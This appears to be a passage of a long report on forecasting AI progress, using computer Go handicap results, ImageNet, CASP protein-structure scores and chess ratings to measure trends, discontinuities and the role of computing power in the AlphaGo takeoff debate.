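Go programs play people whose strength is already known, which puts both on one scale. They play people because nobody can compare a program with perfect play, whereas CASP's assessors can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one. With a shared scale, a forecaster can estimate how far the best program is from the best human, as well as how fast it is improving.

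### From handicap stones to ranks

Go players start at about 30-kyu, and the number falls as they improve. The next grade after 1-kyu is 1-dan, and from there the number rises. Professionals have their own grades, from 1-dan to 9-dan. Since an amateur grade is worth about one stone, a 1-dan who starts with two extra stones should have an even game against a 3-dan.

Nick Wedd uses this rule to convert results into ranks in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info. In November 1997, three trainee professionals, each about amateur 6-dan, gave the program HandTalk an 11-stone handicap. That handicap corresponds to 11 grades, which is five steps from 6-dan down to 1-dan, one to 1-kyu and five more to 6-kyu. HandTalk won two of the three games, so its strength was probably around 6-kyu.

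Wedd also assumes that professional grades are only a third of a stone apart, with a 1-dan professional equal to an amateur of 6⅓ dan and a 9-dan professional equal to an amateur 9-dan. A handicap of *n* stones counts as *n* − ½. A win therefore suggests that the program's strength was at least about:

opponent's rank on the amateur scale − (*n* − ½)

In August 2008 the French program MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap. Kim counts as 8⅔ on this scale, where 1-kyu is zero, so the win suggests a strength of at least 8⅔ − 8½ = ⅙, or about 1-kyu. Six weeks later Kim gave MoGo seven stones and won twice, which suggests that it was no stronger than 8⅔ − 6½ = 2⅙, or about 2-dan. Together the three games narrow MoGo's strength to a range of two or three grades, but they are weak evidence, and MoGo ran on a smaller computer in the last two.

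On this scale, the professional range from 1-dan to 9-dan covers only 2⅔ stones, so a program that gained a stone a year would cross it in less than three years.

The scale is less precise than the arithmetic implies. Countries and Go websites rate players differently, but Wedd treats nearly all of their ranks as equal. The starting point is also uncertain, because another page of computer-go.info puts the best programs of 1997 at around 1-kyu instead of 6-kyu, a difference of five years' progress at a stone a year.

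### The Ing prize runs out

Ing's top prize of 40 million Taiwanese dollars was worth about US$1.3 million in 2000. According to Smart Games, the website of the Go programmer David Fotland, a program had to beat a top professional in a best-of-seven match to win it, while Wedd's list mentions only trainees as opponents. A forecast about the prize could have resolved differently under the two descriptions, but no program played well enough for the difference to matter.

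The offer ended with the November 2000 tournament in Guiyang, China. Wulu, a Chinese program, beat 13 others to win the tournament, then lost the last three prize games at nine stones, according to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*. The tournament games were full of elementary mistakes. In three crucial games, the program that was behind placed unreasonable stones inside its opponent's territory and won because the opponent failed to answer properly. Go4++ kept this up for 90 moves in one game, while its opponent passed about ten times.

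People at the tournament heard a rumour that the contest would continue for another ten years. If it had, programs would probably have won several more prizes. A program as strong as MoGo was estimated to be in August 2008 needed only about six stones against a 6-dan trainee, so it could have won the prizes at nine, eight and seven stones.

### The stall before 2006 and the method that ended it

Chess programs search many moves ahead and then score each position they reach, largely by adding up the value of the pieces. Go has more than 250 possible moves a turn, compared with about 40 in chess, but a bigger obstacle was that nobody could write a good scoring rule. The value of a stone depends on whether its group will survive, and a program may have to search thousands of positions to determine that. Faster processors therefore improved Go programs little between about 2000 and 2006.

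In September 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári published a method that needed no scoring rule, and the French team behind MoGo was working on a similar one. Programmers call the approach Monte Carlo tree search. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, which three computer Go researchers wrote in July 2014, describes four steps that the program repeats until its time runs out:

1. Follow promising moves through the tree of positions examined so far, and pick a position at its edge.
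2. Play random legal moves for both sides from there until the game ends.
3. Record the win or loss for every position on the path, and forget the random moves.
4. Add a new position to the tree.

If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time, and those after move B only 54% of the time, A is probably better. To decide which move to examine next, the method of Kocsis and Szepesvári picks the one with the highest value of

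*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *w* is the number of wins in *n* trials of that move, *N* is the number of trials of all moves from the position, and *c* is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is large for moves with few trials, so the program doesn't abandon a good move after a little bad luck. With *c* = 1, a move with 5 wins in 10 trials scores 1.19, and one with 60 wins in 100 scores 0.82, so the program looks at the first again.

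More computing power now helped because it allowed more random games. A measured win rate of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points after 10 games, but only about 0.15 points after 100,000. Many processors can also play random games at the same time.

The results of full-board games show what followed. The last column applies Wedd's assumptions.

| Date | Program | Opponent and handicap | Result for the program | Implied strength |
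|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | HandTalk | Three 6-dan trainees, 11 stones | 2–1 | About 6-kyu |
| August 2008 | MoGo | 8-dan professional, 9 stones | Won | About 1-kyu |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | 4-dan professional, 7 stones | Won | About 1-dan |
| August 2011 | Zen | 6-dan professional, 5 stones | Won | 3- to 4-dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | 9-dan professional, 4 stones | Won | 5- to 6-dan |
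| March 2015 | DolBaram | 9-dan professional, 4 stones | Won | 5- to 6-dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2-dan professional, even | 5–0 | At least 7-dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 9-dan professional, even | 4–1 | Above 9-dan |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, 9-dan professional, even | 3–0 | Above 9-dan |

The table lists only successes, so it makes the programs look somewhat stronger than they were. Even so, progress clearly sped up, from less than half a stone a year between 1997 and 2008 to about a stone and a half a year between 2008 and March 2012.

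Then progress slowed. Programs beat 9-dan professionals with a four-stone handicap every year from 2012 to 2015, but Cho Chikun won when he gave Crazy Stone only three stones in March 2015. The researchers writing in IEEE Spectrum acknowledged the slowdown but still expected programs to reach the top. They also wrote that the best programs already matched the best people on a small nine-by-nine board. That was generous, because computer-go.info lists ten small-board games that Zen played against professionals in November 2012 and February 2014, and Zen lost all ten.

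Late in 2014 programmers began to use neural networks of the kind that had transformed ImageNet. AlphaGo combined tree search with two networks. One picked out a few promising moves, and the other estimated who was winning, which nobody had managed to write as a rule. It learned from games between strong human players and then from playing against itself. Google DeepMind kept the match against Fan secret for more than three months, until Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced the program on 27 January. (In faster, informal games, Fan had won two of five.)

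AlphaGo had a larger team and far more computing power than its rivals, but other programs soon caught up with human professionals. In February 2016, Zen still received a four-stone handicap against an 8-dan professional. It beat 9-dan professionals with three stones in March and two in July, and later that year it won one of three even games against Cho.

### Forecasts of when a program would win

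Forecasters had been guessing for decades when a program would beat a top player. The table shows how far each forecast was from March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee. Lee was one of the best players in the world, but Ke was ranked first. Measuring from AlphaGo's 2017 match with Ke instead would change each error by about a year.

| Who and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A *New York Times* article, July 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or longer | At least 81 years too late |
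| Foresight Exchange, a play-money market, August 1997 | 60% chance of a computer champion before 2020 | On the right side of 50% |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue, 2007 | World-champion level possible within 10 years | Right |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, author of the program Aya, 2011 | Programs overtake people in 4 years | 1 year too early |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher, 2014 | About a decade, if the recent rate continued | 8 years too late |
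| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone, 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling, game researcher, early 2015 | Five years at most | Right |
| David Levy, chess master and author, until 2016 | About 2035 | 19 years too late |

*Notch one more for computers* quotes the prediction of a hundred years, which appeared two months after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. The Foresight Exchange players were far less pessimistic that summer. In *Re*, an email of August 1997, Finney (1997) read their 60% as a sign that a computer champion was unlikely to come soon. Their forecast, made 19 years before the event, gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

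Hsu correctly predicted when computers would master Go, but not how. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he proposed using brute force, as Deep Blue had in chess. A Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn, but Hsu calculated that skipping hopeless lines of play would cut the effective number to the fourth root of 200, or about 3.8. Deep Blue's effective number was roughly √38, or 6.2, because it used fewer such shortcuts. Evaluating the final positions was still hard, and for that Hsu relied on stored results about which groups of stones would survive, and on hardware a million times as fast as Deep Blue. AlphaGo instead examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue and evaluated each one much better. Hsu's forecast earns full marks for accuracy, but because he was wrong about the method, its success is only a weak reason to trust his next one.

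Yamashita extended the curve of programs' strength and was off by a year. A similar calculation needs only the table above and the long-run rate of improvement. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, roughly half of it from better hardware. In March 2012 Zen was about 3½ stones below a 9-dan professional. At one stone a year, a program would have caught up in September 2015, six months before AlphaGo beat Lee.

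Bostrom assumed nearly the same rate, one dan a year, but estimated that reaching the champion's level would take a decade. That estimate could have come from counting each professional grade as a full step, which puts about ten grades between a strong amateur and the champion. But professional grades are only a third of a stone apart, so the distance was much shorter. If so, Bostrom's error came more from misreading the scale than from misjudging the rate of progress.

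Levy had an excellent record of forecasting computer chess. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and won. He later correctly named 1997 as the year the world champion would lose. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he explains why he expected Go to take until about 2035, though he didn't bet on it. Strong players often couldn't say why a move was good, so he assumed that programmers couldn't build that knowledge into a machine. But a neural network could learn from the moves themselves, without any explanation.

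One forecast about Go was backed by a bet. In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked programmers and others when a program would reach 1-dan. John Tromp thought their answers were too optimistic and offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted. Tromp won the bet in 2010 but later lost the rerun to Zen.

The bet was a poor test of Cook's original question. Tromp was 1-kyu in 1997 but had been 2-dan for some years by 2010, so the target had moved up by about two stones. Zen had reached 3-dan on a Go website in 2009, but its developer had said it would not take part. By the time of the rerun, its online rank was 4- to 5-dan, according to American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012). Anyone who told Cook in 1997 that a 1-dan program would exist by 2010 was therefore probably right, even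 though Cook lost the bet.

### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

After AlphaGo beat Fan, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had expected such a win to take another ten years or more. Oremus (2016), in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, compared the win with Coulom's guess of ten years, which *Wired* had published less than two years earlier. Coulom had given that guess reluctantly, adding that he didn't like to make predictions.

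The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replied in 2016 that nobody had rigorously polled experts on Go, and that the few people who had extrapolated the trend weren't far off. Brundage had asked Bowling about the question at a conference a year earlier. He also recalled that a gathering of game researchers had agreed that a large effort by a company such as Google could speed up progress.

His first point is correct, and it undermines any claim about what "experts" expected. The second is only partly right. Yamashita was close, but Bostrom also extended a trend, and his date was eight years too late. Brundage conceded that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015, after the slowdown. A program improving by one stone a year from March 2015 would have reached the top in autumn 2018. Bowling's answer is weaker evidence than a published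 forecast because Brundage reported it only after the event.

"A decade early" is therefore a fair description of Coulom's and Bostrom's forecasts, and Levy was off by more. But more accurate forecasts were possible. Hsu, Yamashita and Bowling all gave dates that were right or nearly right, and the curve of handicap games pointed to the second half of the 2010s even after three flat years. The next section considers whether AlphaGo also broke the trend.

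DeepMind's secrecy strongly affected shorter-term forecasts. On 22 December 2015 the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question on whether an AI player would beat a ranked professional in 2016. AlphaGo had already beaten one in October, but the public didn't know. Forecasters gave a probability of about 20% until DeepMind announced the win in January, and the question closed at 90%, according to Metaculus' *ai beats professional go players* (2015). The increase reflected news of the October win more than any change in the technology.

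Before the match with Lee, forecasters on Metaculus and a similar site, Good Judgment Open, gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning, for a Brier score of 0.12. Lee was confident that he would win. A Good Judgment Open member with the title of superforecaster, which the site's organisers give to people with outstanding records, gave AlphaGo only an 8% chance, for a score of 0.85. Another member asked whether the superforecaster would bet money on that number at favourable odds. The superforecaster agreed that the bet would be an obvious one but declined to make it, saying that the 8% was partly a tactic for scoring points on the site.

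After Lee lost the first two games, opinion swung too far toward AlphaGo. Forecasters gave Lee a 25% chance of winning any of the remaining three, as Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* records, and he won one. If his chances were the same in each game, that forecast implies only about 9% per game.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

Three wins over Ke do not prove that AlphaGo was the better player, since an equal opponent would win three games in a row one time in eight. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) strengthens the case with a later result. In October 2017 DeepMind revealed a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, or odds of about 8 to 1. Such odds multiply on a standard rating scale, so if the May version had even an 11% chance against Ke in each game, or odds of 1 to 8, the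 new version would be his equal. A player with an 11% chance wins three in a row only about once in 750 attempts, so the May version was almost certainly stronger than that, and the new version was almost certainly better than Ke.

The argument assumes that a single number describes each player's strength, so that a program that beats strong players will also beat weak ones. That was already untrue of the programs that competed for Ing's prizes. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, who was only 5-kyu but had practiced against HandTalk for a long time, beat it after giving it a handicap of 17 or 20 stones (computer-go.info lists both figures). Even the lower figure puts HandTalk at about 22-kyu, 16 grades below its level against the trainees a few months earlier. *Computer Go Game Records* also lists wins for Gailly at 12, 13 and 14 stones.

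In August 1998 Martin Müller, a 5-dan amateur who also wrote Go programs, went further by giving Many Faces of Go 29 stones and winning. That result would put the program at about 25-kyu, close to a beginner. Three months later the program won the Ing tournament. Wedd's graph excludes games with handicaps of 18 stones or more, so it omits Müller's win.

Monte Carlo programs seemed to reduce the problem. Because they chose moves partly at random, an opponent could no longer count on the same blunder in the same position, and Wedd considered them harder to exploit, though not immune. Even so, people learned quickly. In a series of games against MoGo in February 2009, every human who both won and lost at the same board size and handicap lost the first game and won all the others.

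Programs far stronger than any professional had such weaknesses too. Researchers trained attacking programs to look for them and found rare positions that the strongest programs badly misjudge, including some in which a group of stones forms a large ring. The attacking programs otherwise played poorly, and ordinary amateurs could beat them. People well below professional level then learned the technique and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. No sensible player would aim for such positions, so programs that learn mainly by playing themselves seldom encounter them, and years of matches against champions would not have revealed the weakness.

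Developers have since trained programs on these positions, which helps against known attacks. But in tests published in 2024, newly trained attackers still won most of their games against the strengthened programs, and there appears to be no complete defence yet. A question about whether a program would beat the world's top-ranked player in a match resolved yes in May 2017. A question about whether a program could beat every amateur, including those who had studied it for months, would still have been open seven years later.

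## How to measure whether a breakthrough broke the trend

People's surprise at results like AlexNet, AlphaFold2 and AlphaGo is a poor measure of how far those results departed from the trend. A discontinuity is a single advance larger than the past trend would predict, and its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts developed a method for calculating this size and applied it to dozens of technologies, from sailing ships to chess programs.

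### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts from the results before the advance. A researcher judges whether they grew by a steady amount or a steady percentage, and takes the average yearly rate. Dividing the new improvement by that rate gives the years of progress it represents. The last step is to subtract the years that actually passed:

discontinuity = (new result − last result) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

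Suppose a technology was at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and is now at 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the measure subtracts the time that actually passed, a field that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has no discontinuity.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it represents at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it represents at least a hundred. It also labels the discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the new result clearly departs from an established trend, because it isn't very surprising for a result to miss a line drawn through scattered points.

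The winning ImageNet error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. It fell 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 9.4 in the second. At the earlier rate, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

### Why the scale changes the answer

A straight line through the error rates of 2010 and 2011 reaches zero before 2022 and then turns negative. An error rate can't be negative, so the trend can't stay linear for long. AI Impacts also argues that cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. It therefore tried two other scales. The first is logarithmic, which counts equal proportional cuts in the error rate as equal progress. The second is the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of photographs a program processes per mistake.

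| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, % | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

On the second and third scales, each point gained counts for more when the error is already low, so AlexNet appears further ahead. The best scale for a forecast is one on which past progress was steady. The first two rounds can't show which scale that is, because any two results lie on a straight line on every scale.

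The estimated rate is also fragile because it rests on only two results. If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point higher, AlexNet would have been 6.4 years ahead on the raw scale, and if it had been one point lower, only 1.5 years. The organisers replaced nearly a third of the categories between the two rounds used to estimate the rate, which could easily have moved the error by a point.

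Another defect of the raw scale is its ceiling. In 2012 a program with no errors would have been 25.8 / 2.4 − 1 = 9.75 years ahead of the trend, so no program could have reached AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. AlexNet's failure to reach it on this scale is therefore no evidence that AI advances smoothly. The other two scales have no such ceiling, and AlexNet fell short on them too.

AlexNet's larger effect was on the speed of later progress. The winning error fell by 9% between 2010 and 2011, but by an average of 40% a year between 2012 and 2015. A forecaster who treated AlexNet as a one-off and assumed the error would again fall at the old percentage rate would have predicted 12.6% for 2015. The actual winning error was 3.57%. AI Impacts usually adopts a faster rate only after two surprising results in a row, which here would have meant waiting for the 2013 results.

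### CASP in 2018 and 2020

CASP has a longer record, but forecasters have to choose which part of it to use. For hard targets, the scores to compare are CASP's averages of 52.9 in 2016 and 65.7 in 2018, and AlphaFold2's median of 87.0 in 2020, from DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). The comparison is approximate because it mixes averages with a median.

Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* gives a longer series for targets of all kinds. The top median score rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002 and stayed there until 2018, when the first AlphaFold raised it by "more than 10 percent". The calculations below treat that as a score of 66. AlphaFold2 then scored 92.4.

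In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi estimated that progress on hard targets in 2018 was about twice the usual rate. The more exact figure was 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016, or 3.6 years of progress in two.

| Advance | Earlier rate, points a year | New gain, points | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, hard targets | AlQuraishi's average for 2012–2016 | 1.8 rounds' worth | 1.6 |
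| 2018, all targets | 0.59 (1994–2016) | 6 | 8 |
| 2020, hard targets | 6.4 (2016–2018) | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| 2020, all targets | 3.0 (2016–2018) | 26.4 | 7 |
| 2020, all targets | 0.79 (1994–2018) | 26.4 | 31 |

AlphaFold2 was therefore between one and 31 years ahead of the trend, depending on the baseline. The 31-year figure comes from a baseline that includes the long plateau. The recent rate was the better baseline for someone forecasting in 2019, because scores had by then beaten the old trend in two consecutive rounds and researchers knew why. AlQuraishi still advised readers to take his own short baseline "with a mountainful of salt".

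AlphaFold2's lead over the trend also depends on the scale. The hard-target results were 47.1, 34.3 and 13.0 points short of a perfect score of 100, which puts AlphaFold2 about four years ahead on the logarithmic scale and ten on the reciprocal one. If errors in the laboratory structures put the real ceiling at 95, the lead on the reciprocal scale grows to more than 15 years. Using a scale of this kind near the top of a test therefore requires knowing the highest achievable score exactly.

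AlexNet's 2012 ImageNet result was further ahead of its prior trend than AlphaFold2's result on the raw scale, and the two were about equal on the logarithmic scale, although AlQuraishi called the ImageNet advance "incremental" by comparison in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. Hard-target scores were already rising fast before AlphaFold2, while ImageNet errors had been falling slowly before AlexNet. Because a discontinuity measures departure from a trend, a very large achievement can produce a small one. AlQuraishi had expected slower progress than the trend implied, and had not expected scores above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s.

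### What changing targets do to the result

Differences in difficulty between rounds can distort these figures. An unusually easy or hard middle round distorts them most, because it shifts the earlier rate and the new gain in opposite directions. If easy targets had added three points to the 2018 score on hard targets, the true figure would be 62.7, and AlphaFold2 would have been three years ahead instead of 1.3. If difficult ones had lowered the score by three points, AlphaFold2 would have been only about four months ahead.

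The assessors checked whether the difficulty of the targets had changed. Abriata and Dal Peraro, in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, warned that the definition of the hardest category might vary from year to year, but judged the 2016 and 2018 targets to be about equally difficult. The organisers' overview of the 2018 round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, likewise found only very small differences over three rounds. According to AlQuraishi, the 2020 targets were harder than those of the previous few rounds, so the figures above probably understate AlphaFold2's lead.

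Better methods can also make the test harder. Assessors often split a large protein into parts and score each one. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* explains that assessors may keep two parts together if some entrant has placed them correctly relative to each other. As entrants improve, the scored pieces tend to grow larger and more complex, which hides some of the improvement.

A cleaner correction is to run the same program in both rounds. Yuan and colleagues did this with ColabFold, a public program that had changed little between 2022 and 2024. On a stricter version of the usual score, ColabFold's average rose from 64.7 to 72.2, while the best entrant's rose from 71.6 to 77.4. The best entrant's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 5.2, so easier targets probably explain its whole gain. Any competition that renews its test could make the same comparison by running an old program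 in each round, with little extra work.

### A smooth curve in chess

Chess has one of the steadiest records in AI. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard computers and publishes their Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never made a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

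The largest jump in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings came in 2008 and equaled about four years of progress at the earlier rate. Part of it came from faster test computers, which the association introduced at about the same time as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, reached the top of its list. Deep Blue's victory over the world champion in 1997 did not affect the ratings because the list did not include IBM's purpose-built machine.

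Whether chess progress was steady also depends on the scale. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, answers readers who objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. If a program gains 50 Elo points a year and then 250 in a single year, the jump puts it four years ahead of trend in Elo points. Measured by the program's odds against a fixed opponent that was its equal before the jump, it is about 12 years ahead. Elo is the better choice for extrapolation because ratings rose in a nearly straight line for decades and the odds did not.

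### Discontinuities in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated substantially in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology to find out how common such events are. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, 15 had one of a hundred years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of the large, robust discontinuities. Nuclear weapons, for example, put the energy released per unit weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend.

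AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It kept those for which it could find data, so the sample was far from random. AI Impacts wanted to learn how easy large discontinuities are to find, and it treats the frequencies it found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The only AI trends were image recognition and chess, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years.

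Some of the large figures depend on the curve assumed for the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that steepened towards a vertical line, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

The survey's yearly rate of large jumps can be misleading when applied to a competition. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, which gives a 1% chance over ten years. But 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, so a competition with ten yearly rounds, each producing one data point, would have a 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or about 13%, chance of at least one. The estimates differ so much because many of the historical series have decades or centuries between results.

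Neither number applies directly to an AI competition. Both come from trends that people picked because they looked abrupt, and a hundred-year threshold makes little sense for a contest that lasts eight years. The type of measure also matters. Large discontinuities appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. AI competitions mostly resemble the second group, though six is a very small sample.

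The survey supports the modest conclusion that a forecaster shouldn't give a large jump a probability of zero. It also contains several cases like AlexNet, in which an advance began a period of faster progress. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

### The dispute over AlphaGo

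Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that AI could advance abruptly. In January 2016, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, he wrote that it came at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, repeating an estimate by AlphaGo's developers. He took the win as a sign that human intelligence is less complicated than people suppose and that current methods were already touching on its foundations. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) added that a later version had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. Yudkowsky also thought it significant that one laboratory was so far ahead of the others.

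Paul Christiano, a researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, expects smoother progress because many developers compete to improve a valuable capability, so a slightly worse version normally exists before a very good one. Little money depended on Go, so a company could make a sudden gain by trying much harder than anyone had before. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether there would have been a discontinuity if strong Go programs had been profitable. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* also favours the view that progress is smoother. It accepts that AlphaGo was a big leap, but notes that Go programs had improved fairly gradually until then and that chess programs took about fifty years to pass from the worst human players to the best.

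The handicap games can be used to test the claim that AlphaGo was a decade ahead. In March 2015 the best program was about 3½ stones below a 9-dan professional, and a year later AlphaGo beat one in an even match. The best program therefore improved by at least 3½ stones in one year.

| Earlier period | Stones gained a year | Years ahead in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to August 2008 | 0.48 | 6.3 |
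| August 2008 to March 2015 | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| Three decades to 2013 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| August 2008 to March 2012 | 1.48 | 1.4 |
| March 2012 to March 2015 | 0 | No finite answer |

No period with measurable progress gives a discontinuity as large as ten years. These figures are minimums, since AlphaGo may have been stronger than Lee Sedol. But at one stone a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a gain of 11 stones, which would have put AlphaGo 7½ stones above Lee. A program that strong would have been very unlikely to lose a game to him, as AlphaGo did. The best estimate is two or three years, a real departure from the trend but much smaller than Yudkowsky believed.

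The three flat years are the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Someone who thought in 2015 that the existing method had reached its limit had no rate of progress to extrapolate, and AlphaGo then succeeded with a different method.

Christiano's explanation fits Go and CASP, where a rich company entered contests that universities and small teams had dominated, but it fits AlexNet badly, because three people at a university produced it. A supporter could reply that few groups had seriously tried neural networks on ImageNet, which left room for a sudden gain. That may be true, but almost any jump can be made to look smooth if people choose the measure of effort afterwards. To test the theory properly, its supporters would have to choose the measure before the next result.

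CASP also bears on Yudkowsky's point about a single laboratory. DeepMind won clearly in 2018. By 2020 other groups had overtaken that performance, and automatic programs, some of them open to the public, had roughly matched the best 2018 results, according to the organisers' overview of the 2020 round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*. DeepMind's new program was by then much further ahead, and other groups beat it on only four targets. One laboratory did take a clear lead twice, which counts against a strong version of the smooth view, but the rest of the field caught up with its 2018 performance in about two years.

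Part of the disagreement is about words. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is continuous but very fast. Progress on ImageNet after 2012 was continuous, but fast enough that the winning error fell by nearly four-fifths in three years. Someone preparing for the consequences would have had little more time than after a single jump.

Each competition curve covers a single task, so the curves can't settle whether AI as a whole will advance abruptly. They could settle whether AlphaGo was an abrupt advance in Go if someone compared it with its rivals on equal hardware. AI Impacts once listed this as a particularly important case to measure, in a passage that Nuño Sempere quotes in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, but its 38 trends do not include Go.

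## Computing power, money and data behind the progress curves

Programs improve because people put time, money, computing power and data into them. Extending a progress curve assumes that these inputs will keep growing as before, which is a strong assumption in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. If chip performance per dollar doubled every two years, that would account for only a 1.4-fold rise a year, so most of the growth must come from higher spending.

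Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 100 points to a program's rating, and that the small teams in a contest double theirs every two years. The curve rises by 50 points a year. Then a company enters with the same method and 64 times the computing power. That is six doublings, or 600 points, so the contest appears to make 12 years of progress at once. The company's result would lie on the old line if ratings were plotted against computing power instead of time. A curve can also flatten just because teams have stopped buying faster machines, which could be mistaken for a slowdown in better methods.

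### AlphaGo's machines and team

AlphaGo partly fits this pattern. Its largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, more than anyone had reported using for Go, and 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo. Its rivals came from much smaller teams. One or two people at Facebook built darkforest, which also used a neural network and had reached amateur 5-dan on a Go website by early 2016.

More hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. In the tests DeepMind published in 2016, the program had an Elo rating of 2,181 with one graphics processor and 3,168 with 280, which implies odds of about 290 to 1 in favor of the larger version in a game between the two. But most of the gain came from the first few chips. The rating reached 2,890 with eight graphics processors in a single machine, and going from eight to 280 added only 278 points.

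Miles Brundage, who disputed the claim that AlphaGo came a decade early, argued in 2016 that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before calling a result a break in the trend. He suggested tracking separately what small teams can do with modest computing power and what large teams can do with a great deal of it. On this view, comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes the two categories. AlphaGo had also learned from a large collection of online games between people, and some progress is to be expected when many experts work on one problem. Brundage still thought the win was impressive, but less sudden than it looked.

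A jump in performance may be large partly because nobody made a serious attempt sooner. Brundage thought that DeepMind's methods would probably have fallen short on the hardware of 10 or 20 years earlier. If DeepMind had first tried them 10 or 20 years later, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step.

Adjusting for hardware can't establish how much of the gain came from the new method. In DeepMind's tests, Crazy Stone had an Elo rating of about 1,930 on 32 ordinary processors. AlphaGo was about 250 points ahead with one graphics processor and 1,240 ahead with 280. Neither comparison is fair, because AlphaGo's networks ran very slowly without graphics processors and Crazy Stone would not have benefited from them. AlphaGo's method was better partly because it could use extra hardware to play better, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between method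 and hardware. Effort is even harder to adjust for, because nobody knows how much an additional researcher improves a program's play.

### Separating better methods from more computing

Grace made one of the first broad attempts to separate the contributions of hardware and software to progress. For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much of the programs' improvement came from faster hardware and attributed the rest to software. Across the six fields, better methods contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. The rate of software improvement varied widely by field. Some programs for planning problems with whole-number quantities roughly doubled in speed each year on the same hardware, while programs for a type of logic puzzle improved by only 5–15% a year in competitions. Grace warned that the estimates are probably high because people tend to write about fields that have improved quickly.

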